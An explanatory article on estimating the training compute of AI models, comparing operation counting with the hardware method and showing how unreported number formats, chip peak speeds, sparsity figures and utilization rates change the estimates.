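# Estimating the training compute of past AI models when papers omit number format and hardware

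## Two ways to estimate training compute, and what papers leave out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of scientific notation. Chip specification sheets list speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a total. By convention, training compute includes only the training of the final version of the model, not failed runs or preliminary experiments. Totals differ enormously between models. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron, a 1958 neural network, at 7 × 10⁵ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

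Researchers use training compute figures to study how AI performance grows with scale and, as in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), to work out the carbon emissions of training. Regulators use them too. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose and that one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk.

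Developers seldom publish a model's total training compute, so others have to estimate it from what the paper reports. They can use operation counting, which starts from the model and its training data, or the hardware method, which starts from the chips and how long they ran. Only the hardware method requires the number format (how many bits the chips used for each number and how those bits were divided up), which papers often omit.

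Mixing two conventions for counting operations puts either kind of estimate off by a factor of two. Nearly all of a neural network's operations consist of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Chips do this in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which some authors and software tools count as one operation. Manufacturers count it as two when they state a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, also counts it as two in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

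### Operation counting

Training runs examples through the network many times over. In the forward pass the network turns an input into an output. In the backward pass the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error, so that it can adjust the parameters. The count is then

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

where an epoch is one full run through the training data. The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that costs about twice as much. The backward pass costs that much because each layer needs two calculations, one for the gradient of its own weights and one for the error signal that goes back to the layer before it. Each takes roughly as many operations as the layer's forward pass.

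Epoch AI treats the factor of 3 as a heuristic, and it has exceptions. The first layer of a network has no earlier layer to send an error signal to, so its backward pass can take about as much compute as its forward pass. When batches are very small, the compute used to update the weights, which estimators normally ignore, can raise the ratio of backward to forward compute in the other layers to three to one.

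Some authors state the FLOP for a forward pass. If they don't, the estimator adds it up layer by layer. A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 × N × M FLOP. Hence the rule of thumb that a forward pass costs two FLOP per parameter. In a dense transformer, the standard architecture for language models in the version where every parameter works on every token (a token is a word or piece of a word), the whole calculation shrinks to

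training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, also derives the factor of 6 by counting 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and get 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Repeated tokens count each time they are used, so for another model in the same document, which made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, the Commission enters about 10 trillion tokens.

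The shortcut fails when a network doesn't use each parameter in exactly one multiply-add. Convolutional networks, long the usual choice for images, apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so each parameter is used in many multiplications and the estimator has to count connections instead of parameters. Word embeddings are look-up tables that hold many parameters but perform no arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks (the experts), so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, counts only the active experts.

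### The hardware method

The hardware method ignores the inside of the model:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The product of the first two terms is the chip-time. For example, four GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for training) running for five days give 20 GPU-days. Peak FLOP/s is the chip's highest speed as stated by its manufacturer. Utilization is the share of that peak the run reached. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

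AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, makes a convenient test, since its authors gave enough detail for both methods. OpenAI did both sums in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. The AlexNet paper reports a training time of between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. The card's peak is 1.58 TFLOP/s, or 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, and OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

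OpenAI expressed the result in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so AlexNet comes to 0.0058 of them. Counting the operations instead gives

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The factors as OpenAI prints them multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷; the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

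The two results differ by about 7%, but the hardware method is too imprecise to expect agreement this close. Reading "between five and six days" as five gives 0.0052, and reading it as six gives 0.0063. The 33% utilization figure came from OpenAI's general experience, not from a measurement of AlexNet, and 50% would have given 0.0087. OpenAI warns that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two, and the two methods agree less closely for other models.

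### Where the number format comes in

The AlexNet operation count doesn't depend on number format, because multiplying two matrices takes the same number of multiplications and additions whether each entry has 32 bits or 8. The hardware estimate uses the chip's peak speed, which can be several times higher in one format than in another. For AlexNet, the estimator didn't have to guess which peak to use, because the GTX 580 had no low-bit mode faster than its 1.58 TFLOP/s in FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format.

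With newer chips, an unreported number format has to be guessed. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator with a billion parameters, for which the developer published only the chip-time of 200,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100. Assuming a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization, the Commission estimates about 10²³ FLOP, which is right at the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. It does not mention a number format, but 300 TFLOP/s is close to the A100's peak for 16-bit numbers. The chip's peak in plain FP32 is 19.5 TFLOP/s, which at the same utilization would give 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a factor of fourteen below the threshold. Plain FP32 would be an odd choice for a run of that size on an A100, so the Commission's assumption is probably the better one, but the result depends on it.

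Estimators therefore count operations when they can. Epoch AI prefers counting for its database because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilization, and OpenAI counted for most of the papers in its analysis and used GPU time for "a significant minority". Estimators switch to GPU time when they can't complete the count. The developer may have kept the size of the training set or the number of parameters secret, the paper may describe the architecture too loosely to reconstruct, or the architecture may be so intricate that adding up its layers is too much work. For Xception, an image classifier, OpenAI lists only a hardware calculation: 60 K80 GPUs for 30 days at 8.5 TFLOP/s and 33% utilization, or 5.0 petaflop/s-days. With no count to compare it against, an error in any of those terms would go unnoticed.

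### How a number format works

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that give a power of two, and mantissa bits that give the digits multiplied by that power. For example, 6.5 is binary 1.101 times 2², so the exponent is 2 and the mantissa holds the digits 101. The chip doesn't need to store the leading 1 because ordinary values always have it.

Adding exponent bits to a number format widens its range, the span between the largest and smallest numbers it can hold, while adding mantissa bits increases its precision, or how finely it divides that span. If the total number of bits is fixed, a format with more range has less precision.

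| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| TF32 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

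Despite its name, TF32 uses only 19 bits when the chip multiplies, though its values occupy 32 bits in memory. It has the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. BF16 also keeps the range of FP32, but cuts off most of the mantissa to fit in 16 bits. FP8 comes in two layouts, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Developers typically use E4M3 for weights and for the values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which vary more in size. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. It is too coarse to use unless software groups the numbers into small blocks and stores a separate scaling factor for each block. INT8, which also appears on specification sheets, has no exponent and holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. Developers use it mainly to run trained models.

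Training purely in a 16-bit format tends to go wrong in two ways. The first problem is limited range. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 rounds anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, so part of the learning signal is lost. BF16 avoids this problem. The second problem is limited precision, which is worse in BF16 than in FP16. If a weight equals 1 and a training step should add 0.0001, FP16 rounds the sum back to 1 because the next number it can represent is about 1.001. The weight stays at 1 however many such steps follow.

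Mixed precision is the usual remedy. The chip does the large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the operations, in a low-bit format, and the software keeps the sensitive quantities in FP32. Those normally include a master copy of the weights, which receives the small updates, and the running averages kept by the optimizer (the part of the software that decides the size of each update). The chip also usually adds up the products of each matrix multiplication in FP32, so that rounding errors do not accumulate over thousands of additions. Steps such as normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, often stay in FP32 too. With FP16, the software also uses loss scaling. It multiplies the error by a large constant before the backward pass, so that small gradients do not round to zero, and divides the gradients by the same constant afterwards.

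The hardware method uses the chip's peak speed for the number format of the multiplications. A run that keeps its weights in FP32 and multiplies in BF16 needs the BF16 peak, even though much of the data in memory is FP32. Knowing that the weights were "stored in FP32" is therefore not enough to choose the right peak. Knowing only that the run used "mixed precision" is nearly enough on chips that run FP16 and BF16 at the same speed, provided that the run did not use FP8.

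### What authors report

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 open-weight language-model releases, from 17 families, against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scheme for grading what AI developers disclose. Only OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, and only Llama 1 and BLOOM met the criterion for training time. Nineteen releases met the criterion for hardware, which requires both the type and the number of chips.

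The criteria are strict, and a report can fail even if it states the training compute. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for a reader who only wants the number, but it failed because it does not explain how Meta measured or estimated that figure. Disclosure also does not improve steadily over time. OLMo 3 lost the credit for compute that OLMo 2 had earned, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the credit for hardware that DeepSeek-V3 had earned.

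Operation counting usually works for these models despite the gaps. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, and 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion for the size of the training data. The hardware method would work far less often, since only Llama 1 and BLOOM met the criteria for both hardware and training time. None of the 24 criteria covers the number format, so a release could meet them all without disclosing it. The three Mistral releases in the sample met neither the data-size criterion nor the hardware one, so each method is missing at least one input.

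Research papers report hardware less consistently. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Of these, 49.6% name an identifiable GPU model, and 38.5% give both the model and the number of GPUs, the first two things the hardware method needs. Some of the remaining papers may not have involved any training.

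*Please Report Your Compute* found that no paper with an award or honourable mention at three major AI conferences of 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute in unambiguous terms such as FLOP. It calls for every paper to report its FLOP total and rejects training time plus hardware as a substitute. It also recommends, in a footnote, stating the number format.

The conferences' own forms still do not require authors to report the number format. The NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), covers the type of chip, memory, running time and total compute, but not the format. That paper reports a main run on 32 A100s for approximately two days, which is typical of the information available to an estimator. In 2026 CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, made a compute reporting form mandatory for all submissions. The form's compulsory hardware section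 has fields for the type and number of GPUs, but mixed precision appears only in an optional section, and authors can withhold their computational data altogether if they explain why. On one completed CVPR form, the authors filled in the optional field, reporting FP16 mixed precision, and listed a single A100, but left the training time blank.

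## Why one chip has several peak speeds

A GPU contains separate circuits for different kinds of arithmetic, and the manufacturer works out a peak speed for each of them:

peak FLOP/s = number of circuits × multiply-adds per clock cycle × 2 × clock speed

The V100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2017, has 5,120 ordinary cores. Each completes one FP32 multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). The clock runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second, so the FP32 peak is 5,120 × 1 × 2 × 1.53 × 10⁹ = 15.7 TFLOP/s. The same chip also has 640 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each completes 64 multiply-adds per cycle, so their peak is 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10⁹ = 125 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2017) lists both as peaks of the V100, although they differ by a factor of eight.

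### Why fewer bits run faster

A circuit that multiplies two numbers multiplies every digit of one mantissa by every digit of the other and adds up the results, much like long multiplication on paper. An FP32 mantissa has 24 bits, counting the leading 1 that the chip doesn't store, so the circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 needs 11 × 11 = 121, BF16 needs 64 and FP8 in its E4M3 layout needs 16. Real multipliers take shortcuts, but their size still grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. A designer can therefore fit several low-bit multipliers into the space of one FP32 multiplier.

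Shorter numbers also take up less memory and cache, travel faster from memory to the cores, and let a matrix multiplication use fewer instructions, according to NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8*, an introduction to training in 8 bits.

The width of the numbers, rather than the size of the multiplier, seems to decide the peak. On the A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2020, BF16 and FP16 both reach 312 TFLOP/s, although BF16 has a shorter mantissa and so needs a smaller multiplier. TF32 has the same mantissa length as FP16 but occupies 32 bits in memory, and it reaches only 156 TFLOP/s. Krashinsky and Giroux (2020), two NVIDIA GPU architects, state in their talk *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* that speed tracks the width of the inputs. The A100 also follows this rule below 16 bits, reaching 624 trillion operations per second in INT8, 1,248 trillion in INT4 and 4,992 trillion with single-bit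 inputs.

A format with fewer bits raises a chip's peak speed only if the designers chose to accelerate that format. The K80, a card from 2014, gains nothing from FP16; AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists it at 8.74 TFLOP/s in both FP16 and FP32. NVIDIA's current generation, Rubin, runs FP8 at 17,500 TFLOP/s. INT8 also uses 8 bits, but the table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin at only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, which is slower than the A100 of six years earlier.

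### One matrix multiplication through a tensor core

A V100 tensor core performs one operation, D = A × B + C, on 4 × 4 matrices. A and B hold FP16 numbers, while C and D can hold FP16 or FP32. Each of the 16 entries of D is the sum of four products and one entry of C, so the operation takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds. The tensor core completes 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle.

*Using Volta Tensor Cores* (Larkin, 2018) describes how a tensor core computes a single entry of D. The tensor core takes the four FP16 numbers in one row of A and the four in one column of B, multiplies them in pairs, and keeps every digit of each product. Two 11-bit mantissas give a product of at most 22 bits, which fits into the 24 bits of FP32. For example, the smallest FP16 number above 1 is 1.0009765625, and its square is about 1.00195408. FP16 would round that to 1.00195313, but the tensor core keeps it unrounded.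 The tensor core then adds the four products to the entry from C in FP32 and writes out the total.

The matrices in a neural network are often thousands of numbers wide, so software cuts them into tiles and feeds them in one at a time. The D from one step becomes the C of the next. An entry that sums 4,096 products takes 1,024 such steps, and the running total stays in FP32. In FP16, a total growing by 1 at a time would stop at 2,048, just as very small updates leave an FP16 weight of 1 unchanged.

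Krashinsky and Giroux compare the work a chip does to multiply two 16 × 16 matrices with and without tensor cores. The multiplication takes 4,096 multiply-adds. Their figures are for a quarter of a streaming multiprocessor, a building block repeated 80 times in the V100 and 108 times in the A100.

| | Ordinary FP32 cores | V100 tensor cores | A100 tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 128 | 16 | 2 |
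| Register reads and writes | 512 | 80 | 28 |
| Clock cycles | 256 | 32 | 16 |

Registers are the small, fast memory next to the cores. On ordinary cores, each instruction performs 32 multiply-adds, reading three sets of numbers from the registers and writing one, so 128 instructions make 128 × 4 = 512 register accesses. A tensor core reads a tile once and uses each number in it several times, so it needs far fewer accesses. Ordinary cores take 256 cycles for the same work that takes tensor cores 32 cycles on the V100 and 16 on the A100. This explains why peak speed rises by a factor of eight on the V100 and sixteen on the A100, from 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP32 to 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 on the latter.

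NVIDIA has kept enlarging the tiles. NVIDIA says the tensor cores in its Rubin architecture are twice as fast per clock cycle as those in Blackwell, the previous generation, because they take in twice as much data along the dimension that the two matrices share. A multiplication that needed four passes on Blackwell needs two on Rubin.

### Peak speeds by chip and format

The table gives peak speeds in TFLOP/s for one chip or, for the K80, one card with two GPUs. All figures are for dense matrices, meaning the chip doesn't skip zeros. They come from NVIDIA's K80 brochure, P100 page, V100 datasheet (2019), A100 description (2020) and Vera Rubin page, except those for the H100, the B200 and Google's TPUs, which are commonly quoted values. Where a chip has both server and plug-in versions, the table uses the server version.

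| Chip | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Fastest ÷ slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (2014) | 8.74 | – | 8.74 (FP16) | – | – | 1 |
| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | – | 21.2 (FP16) | – | – | 2 |
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | – | 125 (FP16) | – | – | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | – | – | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 30 |
| B200 (2024) | 75 | 1,100 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 120 |
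| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 269 |
| TPU v2 (2017) | – | – | 46 (BF16) | – | – | – |
| TPU v3 (2018) | – | – | 123 (BF16) | – | – | – |
| TPU v4 (2021) | – | – | 275 (BF16) | – | – | – |

The last column overstates the doubt an estimator faces on recent chips. Hardly anyone would train a large model on Rubin in plain FP32, since that would waste more than 99% of the chip's fastest speed. Rubin's FP32 figure is also debatable. Wccftech's table gives 130 TFLOP/s for FP32 but 400 TFLOP/s for SGEMM, the standard routine for multiplying FP32 matrices, which would lower the ratio from 269 to 88. For many runs the realistic choice is between FP32 and a 16-bit format, which differ in peak speed by a factor of 8 on the V100, 16 on the A100, 15 on the H100 and about 30 on the B200 and Rubin. TF32, which some software turns on by default, always runs at about half the 16-bit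 speed.

The TPU v2, v3 and v4 are simpler because each has only one peak to use, even when the estimator doesn't know the number format. Their matrix units take BF16 inputs and accumulate in FP32, and Google gives no separate peak for FP32 matrices. Software can imitate an FP32 multiplication by splitting each number into several BF16 pieces, but the chip then performs several BF16 multiplications for each one in the model.

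On the H100 and B200, the two generations before Rubin, FP8 is twice as fast as BF16. On Rubin it is 4.4 times as fast, as Vladimir Nesov wrote in a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. NVIDIA's specifications confirm this ratio, with dense speeds of 17.5 PFLOP/s for FP8 and 4 PFLOP/s for BF16. From the B200 to Rubin, FP8 became 3.9 times as fast, and BF16 only 1.8 times. Mistaking an FP8 run for a BF16 run therefore halves the compute estimate on an H100 but cuts it to less than a quarter on Rubin.

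### A V100-day, read three ways

Suppose a paper says only that training took one day on one V100. At full peak, which no real run reaches, the day could contain any of these totals:

| Reading | Peak | FLOP in 86,400 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 1.36 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP16 without tensor cores | 31.4 TFLOP/s | 2.71 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP16 with tensor cores | 125 TFLOP/s | 1.08 × 10¹⁹ |

The V100's 31.4 TFLOP/s is the speed of its ordinary cores when each handles two FP16 numbers at once. This figure is easy to overlook because the 2019 datasheet lists only double precision, single precision and "tensor performance". NVIDIA published it in a 2020 comparison of the V100 with the A100.

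Epoch AI leans towards this middle figure. According to its guide, tensor cores often place conditions on the model, such as requiring certain matrix dimensions to be multiples of 8. Epoch expects few models to meet these conditions, so it suggests using the ordinary FP16 speed, or keeping the tensor core speed and assuming a lower utilization.

That is reasonable for an early V100 run on a network with irregular layer sizes. It fits transformers less well, because their layer widths are usually multiples of 8, such as 768, 1,024 or 4,096. For a transformer trained in mixed precision, the tensor core figure is the better starting point, and the middle figure would make the estimate four times too low. The error can be larger on the A100. With tensor cores, that chip reaches 312 TFLOP/s in either FP16 or BF16. Without them, it reaches 78 in FP16 but only 39 in BF16, which would make a BF16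 estimate eight times too low.

### Traps in the datasheets

An estimator who knows the number format can still copy the wrong peak speed, most often by taking a figure that assumes sparsity. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet lists two speeds for FP16, "312 TFLOPS | 624 TFLOPS*", and the second applies only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The tensor core then skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, but NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them.

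Training rarely benefits from the sparsity speed-up, which requires half of the network's weights to be zero. In NVIDIA's own recipe, developers train the network with all its weights, set half of them to zero, and then train the rest a little further, so the speed-up comes when the finished model is used. In 2020, NVIDIA described sparse training as "an active research area". The hardware method should therefore use the A100's 16-bit peak without sparsity, which is 312 teraFLOP/s.

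The doubled figures also coincide with other entries in the table. On the A100, 312 TFLOP/s is both the dense BF16 speed and the sparse TF32 speed. *A100 Performance* (Hinsche, 2020), a set of NVIDIA slides, advertises the sparse TF32 figure as "FP32 training" at 312 TFLOP/s, a twentyfold gain over the V100. The next slide lists plain FP32 at 19.5 TFLOP/s, so a reader who used the advertised speed for a plain FP32 run would overestimate its compute by a factor of sixteen.

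Halving a sparse figure gives the dense one for the A100, but not for every chip. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is 50 PFLOP/s in NVFP4, its version of FP4, which a footnote marks as sparse. The dense figure is 35 PFLOP/s, not the 25 that halving would give. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists the two figures as "inference" and "training" performance and describes them as 5 and 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell. It doesn't mention sparsity, at least in its summary of the chip. Both multiples imply about 10 PFLOP/s for Blackwell, which is the dense speed of the version in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, slightly faster than the B200 in the table. The fivefold gain therefore compares a sparse figure for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell.

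On NVIDIA's recent GeForce consumer graphics cards, tensor cores run FP16 at full speed only if they also accumulate in FP16. With FP32 accumulation the speed halves, from 142 to 71 TFLOP/s on the RTX 3090 and from 330 to 165 on the RTX 4090. Training software normally accumulates in FP32, so the lower number is the right one for estimating training compute. The data-centre chips have no such penalty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists the V100 at 125 TFLOP/s and the A100 at 312 with either kind of accumulation.

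Because of the halved rate, moving from plain FP32 to FP16 with FP32 accumulation only doubles the peak speed of the RTX 3090 (35.6 TFLOP/s in FP32) and the RTX 4090 (82.6 TFLOP/s in FP32). If a paper doesn't state which of the two formats it used, an estimate of peak speed can therefore be off by a factor of two on these cards, compared with sixteen on an A100.

Peak speed also depends, to a smaller extent, on the version of the chip. NVIDIA sells many of its data-centre GPUs both as PCIe cards, which plug into an ordinary expansion slot, and as modules for purpose-built servers (SXM or NVLink versions), which usually draw more power and run faster. The P100 reaches 18.7 TFLOP/s in FP16 as a PCIe card and 21.2 in the server version. For the V100, the tensor core figures are 112 and 125. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Theoretical TFLOPS for FP16, BF16 and TF32 for tensor and non-tensor*,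 reproduces early H100 specifications with a wider gap, 800 TFLOP/s for the PCIe card and 1,000 for the module. Epoch AI recommends assuming the server version if the model probably trained on a cluster. That is a sensible default, but the server version isn't always faster. Both versions of the A100 have the same peak of 312, and the V100S, a later PCIe card, reaches 130, more than the V100 server module.

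Clock speed matters most for old cards. A GPU has a base clock and a higher boost clock, which it can hold while it stays within its power and temperature limits. NVIDIA's October 2014 datasheet gives the K80 a peak of 5.6 TFLOP/s in FP32, and its November brochure gives 8.74 for the same card. The board's technical specification, NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator*, lists a base clock of 560 MHz and a boost clock of up to 875 MHz. With 4,992 cores each doing two operations per cycle, the base clock gives the 5.6 peak and the maximum boost clock gives 8.74. OpenAI assumed 8.5 TFLOP/s per K80 for Xception, and using the base-clock figure instead would cut the estimate from 5.0 to 3.3 petaflop/s-days.

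NVIDIA states the V100's and A100's peak speeds at boost clock. If a chip slows down under sustained load, its utilization measured against that peak already includes the loss. Multiplying that utilization by a base-clock peak would count the slowdown twice.

Datasheets also change after launch. In July 2017 NVIDIA listed the V100 server module at 15 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 120 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores. NVIDIA later revised these to 15.7 and 125. The early H100 table in the forum thread lists 60 TFLOP/s for FP32, but the final figure is 67.

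## How much of the peak a training run reaches

An estimator who uses the hardware method usually has to take the utilization (the speed a run reached divided by the chip's peak speed) from other runs. This is risky because authors disagree about which operations to count, and because the same run has a different utilization depending on which number format's peak speed is used.

### Which operations and which peak

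Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, one forward and one backward pass for each example. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executed. HFU is higher than MFU when the software uses activation recomputation to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which may not fit on the chip in a large model, so the software can discard most of them and compute them again when needed. Full recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, raising the total work from the equivalent of three forward passes to four.

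Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measured the effect of recomputation in mixed precision on NVIDIA's A100. On 2,240 of these chips, a model with 530 billion parameters reached an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% when the software recomputed only some steps that take little compute. With full recomputation the HFU would be about 42.1% × 4/3 = 56%, so the chips were about equally busy in both cases. Operation counting leaves out repeated work, so the hardware method gives a comparable total only if it uses the MFU. Using the HFU of a run with full recomputation would make the estimate a third too high.

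Authors also differ on how to count attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. The shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens ignores it. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it, and puts the cost of one token at

6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text in tokens. The second term assumes that every token attends to every other. In most language models a token attends only to earlier ones, which takes half the work. The choice can matter: for the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report an MFU of 43.7% with the full term and 38.9% with half of it.

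Authors commonly use the dense BF16 peak as the denominator, even on chips that have faster formats. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing systems for language models, defines MFU this way. The denominator can also be wrong. The code printed in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* lists peaks that a comment describes as FP16 only, but its entry for the RTX 3090 is 35.58 TFLOP/s. That is the card's plain FP32 speed, half its FP16 speed with FP32 accumulation, so the code would report twice the true utilization for a mixed-precision run.

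Finally, a utilization rate can describe a run's steady state or the whole run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady-state pre-training on NVIDIA's B300, but 18% when the slow steps after restarts are included. Anyone estimating compute from total chip-time alone needs the lower figure.

### Why utilization falls when the format gets faster

A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory. The V100's memory delivers about 900 GB per second, so the chip has to perform 17 operations for each byte it moves to keep its ordinary cores busy at 15.7 TFLOP/s, and 139 to keep its tensor cores busy at 125 TFLOP/s.

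Multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices takes 2 × 256³, or about 34 million, operations. In FP32, the two inputs and the result occupy 786,000 bytes, so there are 43 operations per byte, which is more than enough for the ordinary cores. In FP16, they occupy half as much, so there are 85 operations per byte, which is too few for the tensor cores to exceed 61% of their peak. Larger matrices can get closer to the peak because operations grow with the cube of the width, while bytes grow only with the square.

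Some layers never come close to the hardware's peak. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, performs only one operation for every four bytes it reads and writes in FP16, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Tensor cores don't make it faster, but halving the size of the numbers does. Steps that mixed precision leaves in FP32, such as normalization, may not speed up at all.

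Chips that train a model together also have to exchange data, and the links between them don't speed up when the cores do. NVIDIA published training speeds for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on one A100 and on eight, using the PyTorch framework. Eight chips were 7.72 times as fast as one in TF32 but only 6.72 times as fast in mixed precision, which cut mixed precision's speed advantage over TF32 from 2.63-fold on one chip to 2.29-fold on eight. Communication is a likely cause, but image loading may also have contributed, since the server had to load images more than twice as fast in mixed precision as in TF32.

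Amdahl's law combines these effects. If a share p of the original running time goes to work that becomes k times as fast, and the rest stays the same, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds in FP32 on a V100, and matrix multiplications take 80 of them. Tensor cores could cut those 80 milliseconds to 10. The other 20 would remain, so the step would take 30 milliseconds and the speed-up would be 3.3 times instead of 8. If the FP32 run reached 50% of its peak, or 7.9 TFLOP/s, the new run would reach 26 TFLOP/s, or 21% of the tensor core peak. If the smaller number format also halved the remaining 20 milliseconds, the speed-up would be 5 times.

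NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance the Ultimate Guide* illustrates Amdahl's law with an image network in which tensor cores make the convolutions six times as fast but the whole network less than twice as fast. The convolutions must therefore have taken less than 60% of the running time before the speedup.

### Measured speed-ups

NVIDIA's *Mixed Precision Training of Deep Neural Networks* reports that eight V100s trained ResNet-50 2.9 times as fast in mixed precision as in FP32, although their peak throughput is eight times as high in mixed precision. The mixed-precision run finished the full schedule in "well under four hours". According to NVIDIA's *Automatic Mixed Precision for Deep Learning*, mixed precision speeds up training by at most about threefold on chips of that generation and the next.

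Multiplying these speeds by the FLOP needed per training image gives FLOP/s. ResNet-50 needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass, so training takes 4.1 × 2 × 3 ≈ 24.6 billion FLOP per image. The usual schedule runs 90 times through 1.28 million images, so finishing in exactly four hours would take 8,000 images per second, or 1,000 per chip. The true speeds on the V100 were therefore somewhat higher than those in the table.

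| Chip and format | Images per second per chip | TFLOP/s | Share of that format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, FP32 | 345 | 8.5 | 54% |
| V100, mixed precision | 1,000 | 25 | 20% |
| A100, TF32 (PyTorch) | 938 | 23 | 15% |
| A100, mixed precision (PyTorch) | 2,470 | 61 | 19% |
| A100, TF32 (TensorFlow) | 909 | 22 | 14% |
| A100, mixed precision (TensorFlow) | 2,375 | 58 | 19% |

On the V100, utilization fell from 54% to 20% when the number format changed. An estimator who doesn't know which format such a run used, and applies the same utilization to each format's peak speed, gets two estimates that differ by a factor of eight, although the actual speeds differed by a factor of 2.9.

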